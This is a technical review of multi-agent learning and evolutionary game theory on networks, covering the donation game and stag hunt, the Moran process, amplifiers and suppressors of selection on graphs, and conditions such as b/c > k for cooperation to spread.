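# Multi-agent learning on networks and the selection of suboptimal strategies

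## The basic model of agents, graphs, learning and selection

Multi-agent learning on networks is the study of populications in which each agent plays a game with a limited set of neighbours and changes its behaviour in response to the results. The agents can be animals, people, firms or computer programs. Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when successful behaviour has more imitators or more offspring. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists, Szabó and Fáth date the real start of that field to two books of the early 1980s, John Maynard Smith's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when players adjust their behaviour by simple rules, whereas classical game theory had assumed that players reason perfectly and find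 the solution at once.

Models of agents learning on networks often produce behaviour that looks like a mistake. Agents may give up some of their own payoff to help neighbours who give nothing back, a whole group may keep an inferior convention, or agents may pursue a goal other than the one their survival depends on. The cause may be the pattern of connections or the rule by which agents change, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

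### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. Each node holds one agent, and agents linked by an edge are neighbours. An agent's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) records the edges in an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever two agents are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, so an agent's degree is the sum of its row. In this model, as in most others, an agent's payoff in a round is the sum of what it earns against each neighbour. An agent with ten neighbours therefore plays ten games a round and has ten times as much to win or lose as an agent with one.

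A few shapes recur throughout the literature:

| Graph | Where the edges run | Degree with 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | From each node to the one on either side | 2 |
| Square lattice | Between adjacent cells of a grid whose borders wrap round | 4, or 8 if diagonals count |
| Complete graph | Between every pair of nodes | 99 |
| Star | From one hub to all the other nodes | 99 for the hub, 1 for the rest |
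| Random graph | Between any two nodes with the same probability p | 99p on average, so about 4 if p = 0.04 |
| Graph with hubs | From each new node, mostly to nodes that already have many edges | Low for most nodes, very high for a few |

Graphs differ in the typical distance between nodes as well as in degree. Two nodes picked at random on a ring of 100 are about 25 steps apart, while for a random graph of the same size with an average degree of 4, the usual approximation, ln N / ln k, gives a little over 3. Graphs with the same degree can also differ in how many of the possible links among an agent's neighbours exist. If each node on a ring is linked to the two nearest nodes on either side, half of the possible links among its four neighbours exist, whereas none exist on a square lattice with four neighbours per node.

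The complete graph represents a population without structure, in which any two agents are equally likely to meet. Biologists call such a population well mixed. Szabó and Fáth point out that a large population also behaves as if well mixed when each agent has only a few partners, provided that it draws new ones at random every round. For structure to matter, agents must keep the same partners from one round to the next.

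The graph stays fixed in everything that follows, so an exploited agent can change only its own behaviour. Some other models let agents cut or redirect links, which lets an exploited agent stop interacting with its exploiter.

### Two games

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, where b is larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 whatever its partner does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. A game with this conflict is called a prisoner's dilemma.

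On a graph, a cooperator with k neighbours, j of whom cooperate, earns 2j − k, and a defector in the same position earns 2j. On a ring where a long block of cooperators sits next to a long block of defectors, each agent inside the cooperative block earns 2 and each agent inside the defecting block earns 0. At the border, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector beside it earns 2. The border defector therefore earns more than its cooperating neighbour, even though cooperators earn more on average than defectors. Whether cooperation spreads depends on whose payoffs the update rule compares.

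In the stag hunt, two hunters who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. (In some published versions, the hare hunter's payoff depends on the partner's choice.) Nobody gains by exploiting a partner, but hunting stag requires trusting the partner to do the same. If a share x of possible partners hunt stag, a stag hunter expects to earn 4x and a hare hunter 3, so hunting stag is better only when x exceeds three quarters. Both "everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are stable, meaning that no single hunter gains by switching. Game theorists call stag Pareto efficient because it gives everyone a higher payoff, and hare risk-dominant because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either.

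### Learning within a life and selection between agents

A population's behavior can change through learning or selection. An agent learns during its own life by trying actions and keeping those that work. For example, an agent using Q-learning, a standard machine learning method, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Under selection, agents, or the rules they use, multiply according to their success.

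Selection on a graph needs an update rule, which determines who is replaced and by whom. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard rules. Under death–birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty node, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Under birth–death updating, an agent is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

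Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, note that the death–birth step can equally describe social learning. A random individual reconsiders its strategy and adopts one of its neighbours' strategies, with a preference for successful ones. The mathematics therefore treats copying a neighbour as selection, even when a person does it deliberately. Which strategies spread depends on a comparison between agents, not on the copier's own trials.

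Learning and selection can also run together at different speeds. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models a population without a graph. In the short run, each player keeps one learning rule and uses it to adjust its strategy against a fixed partner. In the long run, the learning rules themselves spread or disappear according to what they have earned after n steps of learning, where n is called the selection horizon. Selection depends only on a rule's early results when n is small, and on the outcome it eventually reaches when n is large.

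### The replicator equation

The reference case for selection is a very large population without a graph. Let x_i be the share of agents who use strategy i, and a_ij the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. The average payoff of strategy i is then f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j, and the average over the whole population is f̄ = Σ_i x_i f_i. The replicator equation is

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows at a percentage rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff. Szabó and Fáth list the assumptions behind this model, including a very large population, random matching, and strategy changes that are rare compared with play, so that each agent responds to average results rather than to a single round.

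For the donation game, write x for the share of cooperators. Cooperators earn 2x − 1 on average, defectors earn 2x, and the population average works out at x, which leaves

dx/dt = −x(1 − x).

Cooperation shrinks from any mixed starting point. If 99% of the population cooperates at first, that share falls to half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads throughout this period, but the average payoff falls continuously from 0.99 to 0.01.

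The stag hunt gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), where x is now the share of stag hunters. The sign changes at x = 3/4, so a population that starts at 80% stag moves to all stag, and one that starts at 70% moves to all hare. The starting share alone determines the outcome, at least in this version of the model, which has no noise.

According to the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), the replicator equation can be reproduced in finite, step-by-step form on a complete network where each agent considers one random neighbour to imitate. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) derives an equation of the same form for large populations on graphs where every agent has the same degree, provided the game has only a small influence on fitness. In that equation, the graph's effect appears as a correction to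 the payoffs.

### Payoff, fitness and objective

The replicator equation equates payoff with reproductive success and leaves out what agents want. This report distinguishes three quantities. Material payoff is what an agent earns in the game. Fitness determines how often others copy the agent or how many offspring it leaves. The internal objective is what the agent's own learning or choice rule maximises.

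Nowak and colleagues convert payoff F into fitness f with the formula f = 1 + wF, where w, the intensity of selection, measures how much the game affects an agent's fitness compared with other factors. Many of the exact results hold for weak selection, where w is close to zero.

Suppose now that one agent maximises the total earned by both players and meets another that maximises its own payoff, in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Cooperation always adds 1 to the total, so the first agent cooperates. Its partner defects. With w = 0.1 the three quantities come apart:

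| Agent | Value of its own objective | Material payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Maximises its own payoff | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The agent that maximises the total payoff has made the best choice for that goal, since defecting would have reduced the total to 0. But its own payoff is negative, and if only these two agents competed for an empty node, it would win 43% of the time. McAvoy and colleagues found much the same in simulations of the repeated game, where a learner that valued only the joint payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected.

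An objective is mis-specified if it differs from the agent's own material payoff, regardless of how well the agent does. Two agents that both maximise their total payoff earn 1 each, with a fitness of 1.1, while two that maximise their own payoffs earn 0 each, with a fitness of 1. An agent with the mis-specified objective does worse than its partner in a mixed pair, but two agents that share this objective do better than two that maximise their own payoffs. Which effect is larger depends on assortment, the tendency of agents of the same type to meet more often than they would by chance. A graph is one possible source of assortment.

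Economists who study the evolution of preferences similarly distinguish objective payoffs, in money or offspring, from the subjective payoffs that people try to maximise. Mistaken beliefs are separate from preferences, because an agent can want exactly its own payoff and still have a mis-specified model. This means that the set of possibilities it considers about the game or the other players excludes the truth, so it can't learn the truth however long it learns.

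### What "suboptimal" can mean

People may call a strategy suboptimal for any of three reasons, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The strategy may earn its user less than an alternative would if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. Cooperation in the one-shot donation game is a clear example, because the cooperator loses 1 in payoff for each neighbour and only the neighbours benefit.

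A stable outcome may also be worse for everyone than another stable outcome. In a population of hare hunters, each gets 3, although each would get 4 if all hunted stag. No individual hunter is making an error, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Universal defection in the one-shot donation game is not an example, because universal cooperation, though everyone would prefer it, is not stable. It becomes an example when the same partners play repeatedly, because players who answer defection with defection can make cooperation stable too.

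The remaining complaint is that the agent's behaviour follows a mis-specified objective, whether or not this lowers the agent's payoff. Suppose a stag hunter maximises the total for both players and expects its partner to hunt stag with probability x. Hunting stag brings an expected total of 3 + 5x and hunting hare brings 6 − 3x, so this agent chooses stag when x exceeds three eighths. An agent that maximises its own payoff chooses stag only when x exceeds three quarters. At x = 1/2, two agents that maximise the total will both hunt stag and earn 4 each, although each agent's choice looks like an error on its own, because it expects only 2 for itself from stag and could have had a certain 3 from hare.

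### Playing with some, copying others

So far, each neighbour has been both a partner in the game and a possible model to copy, but different agents can fill these roles. Employees, for example, may deal with customers all day and copy their colleagues. Formally, the model has one set of nodes and two sets of edges. The interaction graph specifies who plays whom, and the replacement graph specifies who copies (or replaces) whom. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) includes both graphs in its definition of an evolutionary graph.

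Ohtsuki and colleagues explained why the overlap between the interaction and replacement graphs matters. Neighbours become alike because agents copy one another. Under weak selection, an agent with g neighbours on the replacement graph shares a recent common ancestor with any one of them with probability 1/(g − 1), which is one in three when g = 4. A partner connected only by an interaction edge is no more likely than a random agent to be of the same type. A cooperator's help therefore reaches other cooperators more often than chance only where the two graphs share edges. Under death–birth updating, if each agent has four partners and four models, the ratio b/c that cooperation needs is 4 when these are the same neighbours and 8 when only two neighbours fill both roles. If the graphs share no edges, cooperation is not favoured at any ratio. The derivation is approximate, but simulations on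 random graphs of 100 and 500 nodes agreed with it closely, apart from a small shift due to population size.

Most work, including most of what Szabó and Fáth review, uses a single graph for both roles. Simulations that separate them have given mixed results. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) kept the partners on a square lattice fixed, varied how many players each could copy, and reported that the difference increased cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* studied a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that grows and is then divided equally among them. As the range of copying widened beyond the range of play, cooperation first declined and then recovered or at least stopped declining. This result does not refute the calculation by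 Ohtsuki and colleagues, which concerns the donation game, but it suggests that separate graphs do not always reduce cooperation as they did there.

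## How a graph changes the chance that an inferior type takes over

The effect of a graph is easier to see without a game. Suppose that each agent belongs to one of two types and that each type has a constant fitness, whoever its neighbours are. Residents have fitness 1 and a single newcomer has fitness r. With r = 0.9, the newcomer's chance of reproducing or attracting an imitator is 90% of a resident's. The newcomer's type is inferior if r is below 1, and it is then suboptimal in the sense that an agent using it would do better with the other type.

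The newcomer's descendants eventually either die out or take over the whole population. Biologists call the second outcome fixation, and its probability the fixation probability.

### The Moran process

The standard model of this contest in a well-mixed population is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran described in 1958. The population always has N members. At each step one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member drawn at random. The steps repeat until only one type remains.

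With i newcomers present, their number rises by one if a newcomer reproduces and a resident dies, which has probability

[ri / (ri + N − i)] × [(N − i) / N].

It falls by one with probability

[(N − i) / (ri + N − i)] × [i / N].

Dividing the first expression by the second leaves r, because everything else cancels. A rise is therefore r times as likely as a fall, however many newcomers there are. The process is equivalent to a gambler who starts with one coin, plays at fixed odds and stops at 0 or N coins. The solution to that old problem gives the fixation probability:

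ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A neutral newcomer (r = 1) takes over with probability 1/N, because each of the N members is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

An inferior newcomer with r = 0.9 has a fixation probability of about 0.06 when N = 10, which is more than half the neutral value of 0.1. When N = 100, the probability falls to about 3 in a million, compared with a neutral value of 1 in 100. An inferior type can therefore take over a small group by chance, but it will hardly ever take over a large one. Superior newcomers mostly fail too. With r = 1.1 and N = 100, the formula gives a fixation probability of 9%, so it takes an average of 11 such newcomers for one to displace the inferior residents.

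### Graphs with a single root

In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak moved this process onto a graph. They used birth–death updating and allowed edges to be one-way and weighted. An edge's weight sets how often offspring travel along it.

In one example, N nodes form a line and each individual places its offspring on the node to its right. Nothing replaces the individual at the left end, so its descendants eventually fill the line. A newcomer takes over only if it arises at the left end, so its fixation probability is 1/N whatever its fitness.

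Lieberman and colleagues showed that a newcomer's chance of taking over is 1/N, whatever its r, exactly when the graph has a single root, meaning one node that no other can replace and whose descendants can reach every other node. For N = 100, that chance is 1%. For an inferior newcomer with r = 0.9, this is about 3,400 times the chance in a well-mixed population. For a superior newcomer with r = 1.1, it is down from 9%, so inferior residents survive 100 such newcomers on average instead of 11. If a graph has two roots and each type holds one, neither type can ever eliminate the other. Lieberman and colleagues compare the one-rooted graph to a company in which ideas spread only downwards from the chief executive, whose own ideas prevail regardless of their quality.

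### The isothermal theorem

Most graphs in this literature have two-way edges and no root. On these graphs, the temperature of each node matters. A node's temperature is how often its neighbours' offspring replace its occupant. An individual with k neighbours sends an offspring to each with probability 1/k, so a node's temperature is the sum of 1/k over its neighbours. In a star with 100 nodes, the hub has a temperature of 99 and each leaf (outer node) has a temperature of 1/99. On a regular graph, where every node has k neighbours, each temperature is k × 1/k = 1.

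According to the isothermal theorem of Lieberman and colleagues, a graph whose nodes all have the same temperature has the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population. This includes rings, square lattices and all other regular graphs. On a ring, for example, a block of five newcomers touches residents at two edges. Across each of these edges, newcomers' offspring replace residents at a rate proportional to r/2, and residents' offspring replace newcomers at a rate proportional to 1/2. The ratio is r, as in a well-mixed population. The same ratio holds for any arrangement of newcomers on any isothermal graph, because the edge weights leading out of the newcomers' nodes have the same total as the weights leading in. Clustering makes changes in the number of newcomers less frequent, but it doesn't alter the odds that a change is an increase.

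Later authors have corrected details of the theorem. It was originally stated as "if and only if", but *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) gives a three-node graph that isn't isothermal but still has the well-mixed fixation probability for a randomly placed newcomer. The converse holds only if the probabilities must match for every possible starting group. In *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, Keller and Uğurlu (2024) argue that the original proof was also incomplete, because it assumed that the number of newcomers follows a simple random walk, which need not be true on a graph. They prove a more general version by another method. *Universality of fixation probabilities in randomly structured populations* (2014) proves that nearly isothermal graphs have nearly the well-mixed probability.

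The theorem's more important limit is the update rule. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2014), in *The duality of spatial death-birth and birth-death processes*, proved that under death–birth updating the theorem holds for types that differ in how often they die, but not for types that differ in how often they reproduce. The failure can be small, though. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) reports that under death–birth updating the fixation probability is lower on a ring than on the complete graph for every r except 1. For 100 nodes, this works out to 8.7% instead of 9.0% for r = 1.1, and 3.1 instead of 3.2 in a million for r = 0.9.

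### Why the star can amplify or suppress selection

An amplifier of selection is a graph that raises the fixation probability of superior newcomers and lowers that of inferior ones, compared with a well-mixed population. A suppressor of selection does the reverse, so inferior newcomers are more likely to take over.

The star is the standard amplifier under birth–death updating. On a large star, a newcomer almost always arises on a leaf and can spread to another leaf only through the hub. It must first place an offspring on the hub, in competition with all the other leaves, and that offspring must then reproduce before another leaf's offspring replaces it. Fitness affects both steps, and Lieberman and colleagues found that a newcomer with fitness r does about as well as one with fitness r² in a population without graph structure. They also designed larger graphs called super-stars, which raise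 the effective fitness to r^K for any chosen K. As these graphs grow, any superior newcomer becomes almost certain to take over, and any inferior one almost certain to fail.

Under death–birth updating, the same star suppresses selection. When a leaf dies, the hub's offspring replaces it whatever the hub's fitness, because the hub is the leaf's only neighbour. Fitness matters only when the hub dies, which happens on average once in N steps, and by then the hub's type has spread to many leaves.

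Where newcomers arise matters as much as the update rule. If each newcomer is a mutant offspring that moves to a neighbouring node, birth–death updating puts most newcomers on the hub, because offspring land there most often. Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, add the case in which the mutant stays where it was born and the unchanged copy moves. This is plausible for dividing cells, since either daughter cell could stay at the old site. In this case, death–birth updating puts most newcomers on the hub. The table covers all four cases for a star with 100 nodes, using the formulas of Sharma and colleagues for death–birth updating and the star's transition probabilities for birth–death updating.

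| Update rule | Where newcomers arise | Fixation, r = 0.9 | Fixation, r = 1.1 | Effect of the star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, without a graph | Anywhere | 3 in a million | 9% | None |
| Birth–death | Any node, equally often | 1 in 4 billion | 17% | Amplifies selection |
| Birth–death | Mostly the hub | 1 in 200 billion | 0.4% | Lowers both chances |
| Death–birth | Any node, equally often | 0.9% | 1.1% | Suppresses selection |
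| Death–birth | Mostly the hub | 47% | 52% | Raises both chances |

The inferior type's chance of taking over varies from 1 in 200 billion to almost one in two on the same graph. Much of this difference exists even without selection. Under death–birth updating, a neutral newcomer's fixation probability is proportional to the degree of its starting node, so a newcomer at the hub of this star has a probability of one half. Under birth–death updating, the probability is inversely proportional to degree and is about 1 in 10,000 at the hub.

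The fourth row is probably the closest to social learning. An agent who miscopies a neighbour becomes the carrier of the error, and under death–birth updating every agent is equally likely to be the next to copy. In a star-shaped group, a slightly worse practice that arises this way is nearly as likely to take over as a neutral one.

Other graphs show the same dependence on the update rule. *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* found that most random graphs with two-way edges amplify selection under birth–death updating but suppress it under death–birth updating. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, traced the star's change from amplifier to suppressor to the natural death rate, which counts only deaths not caused by competition from a neighbour's offspring. In their model, a star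 with N nodes suppresses the spread of superior newcomers once this rate exceeds about 1/√N. That threshold is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 10,000, so a large star amplifies selection only if individuals almost never die except by displacement.

### Graphs that amplify under both rules

Until recently, nobody knew of a graph that amplified selection under both rules. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) first explains why one would be hard to find. A starting node that gives a neutral newcomer a higher than average chance of taking over under one rule gives it a lower than average chance under the other. A similar theorem holds for the newcomer's chance of surviving the first change in its numbers.

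They then built such a graph from two parts joined by one edge of very low weight. One part is a strong amplifier under birth–death updating. The other is a fan, made of many triangles that share a hub, which amplifies under death–birth updating. A newcomer that arises in the part that favours it has a good chance of filling that part. Under either rule, the edge weights make migrants travel mainly from the favourable part to the other, so the newcomer usually takes over there too. With 1,001 nodes and r = 1.05, the fixation probability was 44% higher than on the complete graph under birth–death updating and 14% higher under death–birth updating. They also proved that, for large enough populations, such graphs amplify under both rules for any r between 1 and 1.2.

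The range is limited because even a small share of death–birth steps makes amplification transient, meaning that it disappears once the newcomer's advantage is large enough, according to an earlier proof cited by Brewster and colleagues. Mixing the rules can also give a newcomer a higher fixation probability than either rule alone. In a five-node example from *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a neutral newcomer at one particular node has a fixation probability of 6/31 under birth–death updating, 1/6 under death–birth updating, and 1/5 when each step is equally likely to follow either rule. With that even mixture, a neutral newcomer has exactly a 1/N chance from any node of any connected graph with two-way edges.

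These results don't show that a graph can eliminate inferior types under both rules. Svoboda and colleagues consider only newcomers with r of at least 1, and call a graph an amplifier if it helps the superior ones. By that definition, the graph in the last row of the table is also an amplifier, even though an inferior newcomer has a 47% chance of taking over on it.

### Fixation time and long-run fitness

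Amplifiers usually work slowly. Lieberman and colleagues noted that fixation takes longer the more effectively a graph removes the influence of chance, but they ignored this delay by assuming that newcomers are very rare. In *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations*, Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2018) proved that, as N grows, no amplifier can resolve the contest faster, in order of magnitude, than a well-mixed population. They also designed graphs that raise the fixation probability substantially while increasing the time only slightly. These graphs speed up evolution only when superior newcomers appear fairly rarely, because otherwise the time each takeover requires limits the rate of evolution. An inferior type can therefore persist for a long time even on a graph where its replacement is almost certain.

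A population also goes through many takeovers, and in some of them an inferior type replaces a better one. Sharma and colleagues modelled a long series of contests, each ending before the next begins, in which every newcomer's fitness is a random number between 1 and 10. With 100 nodes and death–birth updating, a well-mixed population has a long-run average fitness of 9.9. For large stars, their formulas give 7.5 if newcomers arise equally on all nodes and 6.7 if they arise mostly on the hub. Superior newcomers are more likely to take over in the hub case, but average fitness is lower because so many inferior ones take over too. As a population's fitness approaches the maximum, most newcomers are worse than the residents, so keeping them from taking over matters more.

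A graph can thus keep inferior types common by weakening the link between fitness and success, without making those types fitter. This effect requires unequal nodes or one-way edges, at least under birth–death updating, and it helps any inferior type, so it can't explain why costly cooperation in particular would do well on a regular graph. A cooperator's fitness depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate, so no single r describes it and the isothermal theorem doesn't apply. Lieberman and colleagues found that graphs with identical fixation probabilities at constant fitness can give different results for games. Even on a one-way ring, whether selection favours cooperators depends on which of its two neighbours each individual plays.

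## How cooperation spreads when agents copy their neighbours

In the donation game, a cooperator earns less than a defector with the same neighbours, so selection can favour cooperation only if cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours than their competitors do. Copying creates some of this assortment, but whether it offsets what cooperators lose by helping depends on which agents compete with each other.

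### Clusters on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May began this line of research with *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992). Their agents filled a square lattice, and each played with its eight neighbours and with itself. A cooperator earned 1 from each cooperating partner, and a defector earned g, which was greater than 1. Neither earned anything from a defecting partner. After each round, all agents simultaneously adopted the strategy of the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. The agents had no memory, and the starting arrangement fully determined every later round.

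For g between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly changing patterns, with cooperators making up about 32% of the population. The payoffs at the edge of a cluster explain this. A cooperator on a straight edge has five cooperating neighbours and earns 6, including 1 from the game with itself. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3g, which is less than 6 if g is below 2, so cooperators advance along straight edges. A defector at the corner of a defecting block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5g. If g is above 1.8, that is more than 9, the most any cooperator can earn, so defectors advance at corners.

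*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) reviews many later lattice studies in which cooperators survived by forming clusters. The range of payoffs that lets them survive depends on the update rule, including whether agents update simultaneously and whether chance affects their choices. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, clusters survive under a deterministic rule roughly as long as g < s + 5/3, where s is a cooperator's payoff against a defector and mutual cooperation pays 1. Noise tends to narrow the range.

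A straight edge on a lattice with eight neighbours gives the same condition. If agents don't play against themselves, a cooperator on the edge earns 5 + 3s and the defector opposite earns 3g. In the donation game, these payoffs are 5b − 8c and 3b, so the cooperator earns more if b > 4c.

However, compact clusters aren't essential. Doebeli and Hauert cite simulations in which cooperators persisted over a wider range of payoffs on random graphs with equal degrees than on lattices, even though compact clusters form less easily on the random graphs.

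### The border on a ring

On a ring, the descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken block, which can grow or shrink only at its two borders. The table gives the payoffs of the four agents nearest a border between two long blocks.

| Agent | Payoff | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one place inside its block | 2b − 2c | 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | b − 2c | 1 |
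| Defector at the border | b | 3 |
| Defector one place inside its block | 0 | 0 |

Under death–birth updating, the cooperators gain a place only if the border defector dies. Its two neighbours, the border cooperator (payoff b − 2c) and the inner defector (payoff 0), then compete for the empty node, and the cooperator has the advantage if b > 2c. The cooperators lose a place only if the border cooperator dies. The inner cooperator (payoff 2b − 2c) then competes with the border defector (payoff b), and the cooperator again has the advantage if b > 2c.

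With b = 3, c = 1 and a selection intensity w of 0.1, the cooperator wins each of these contests about 52% of the time. The border defector earns three times as much as the cooperator beside it, but the two never compete for the same place. In both contests, the sign of b − 2c determines which strategy is favoured, whatever the value of w. On long blocks, the threshold for b/c is therefore 2 under strong selection as well, provided fitness stays positive.

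Birth–death updating changes which agents compete. The border moves when one of the two agents beside it reproduces and its offspring replaces the other, so a cooperator earning b − 2c competes with a defector earning b. Each has one cooperating neighbour, so a larger b helps both equally and the cooperator still earns 2c less. In the example, 54% of the border's moves replace a cooperator with a defector.

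Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, derived exact conditions for a ring of N agents under weak selection. They say that selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N and a lone defector's is below it. Under death–birth updating, this requires

b/c > 2 + 4/(N − 4).

Under birth–death updating, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. Under an imitation rule, a randomly chosen agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to fitness. The ratio must then exceed 4 + 18/(N − 6), which is 4.19 for 100 agents, compared with 2.04 under death–birth updating. The threshold is higher because a defector at the border can now keep its strategy, and a higher payoff makes it more likely to do so.

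### Why b/c must exceed the number of neighbours

On graphs of higher degree, a cooperator's descendants usually break up into many groups, which can be arranged in too many ways for a calculation like the one for the ring. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) instead used pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of types occurs in pairs of neighbouring agents and uses these frequencies to estimate how often larger arrangements occur.

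Under weak selection, the local arrangement settles much faster than the share of cooperators in the population, p. If q(C|C) is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, and q(C|D) the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates, then

q(C|C) = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1) and q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

For k = 4 and p = 0.1, 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with about 7% of a defector's.

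Suppose now that a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty node under death–birth updating. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by k − 1, is exactly 1, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour. This extra neighbour is worth b, while helping all k neighbours costs kc. The cooperator therefore has the higher expected payoff when

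b/c > k.

Under birth–death updating, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also benefits from the cooperator it is competing with. Both therefore receive the same benefits, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) later showed in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that birth–death updating never favours cooperation under weak selection on a regular graph, whatever the starting arrangement. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the imitation rule favours cooperation when b/c > k + 2.

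The derivation assumes weak selection, a population much larger than k, equal degrees and a graph without loops. Most real graphs have loops, but simulations on rings, lattices and random graphs, with a million runs for each setting, agreed well with the rule, and better with 500 agents than with 100. On graphs where degree varies, including those with hubs, using the average degree as k worked fairly well. A ratio above k was necessary but not always sufficient, especially when the average degree was 10. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed testing the rule with people on fixed networks, which experimenters later did.

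Selection can favour cooperation in this sense even when cooperation is very unlikely to take over. Ohtsuki and colleagues approximate a lone cooperator's fixation probability in a large population as 1/N + w(b − kc)/2. With 1,000 agents, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.0001, selection raises the probability from 0.1% to about 0.105%. The rule b/c > k also covers the whole process from one cooperator to takeover. Ohtsuki and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, in which some nodes are empty and rare cooperators begin to increase when b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1), or about 5.3 for k = 4.

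### Coalescence times on any graph

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact weak-selection condition for every graph, including weighted graphs. They traced each agent's ancestry backwards in time. Each agent inherited or copied its type from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the ancestry moves from node to node like a random walk. Two agents' ancestries eventually meet, or coalesce, at their most recent common ancestor.

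Let p_ij be the probability that a step from node i leads to node j. The expected time until the ancestries of agents i and j meet, written τ_ij, is zero if i and j are the same agent and otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_l (p_il τ_lj + p_jl τ_il).

In each unit of time, one of the two ancestries, chosen with equal probability, moves one step. A computer can quickly solve the equations for the coalescence times τ_ij, even for a large graph. Allen and colleagues proved that τ_ij also equals the expected total time for which i and j have different types before one type takes over, so coalescence times measure assortment.

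The condition for cooperation needs three averages:

- t₁ is the average coalescence time for an agent and its neighbour.
- t₂ is the average for the two ends of a random two-step walk, which connects an agent to a competitor for the node between them.
- t₃ is the average for the two ends of a random three-step walk, which connects an agent to a neighbour of such a competitor.

These walks can turn back, so their two ends are sometimes the same agent, with a coalescence time of zero.

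Let L be the expected time until one type takes over. A cooperator pays c throughout this time, and its average neighbour cooperates for L − t₁ of it. An agent two steps away pays c for L − t₂ and receives b for L − t₃. Under death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if the cooperator does better than this competitor:

b(L − t₁) − cL > b(L − t₃) − c(L − t₂).

L cancels, leaving b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, the ratio b/c must therefore exceed

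t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

On an unweighted regular graph, the equations give t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. The threshold is then (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is the finite-population version of b/c > k. The table shows this threshold for 100 agents.

| Degree k | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Ratio b/c that cooperation needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 98 | 147 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 99 | 98 | 122 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 99 | 98 | 107 | 12.25 |

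For k = 2, the formula agrees with the exact ring result of Ohtsuki and Nowak. As k increases, agents three steps apart become almost as alike as neighbours, so cooperators gain less from their position. At k = 50, t₁ and t₃ are equal, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. For larger k, t₃ is smaller than t₁ and selection can favour spite, in which agents reduce their own payoff to harm neighbours.

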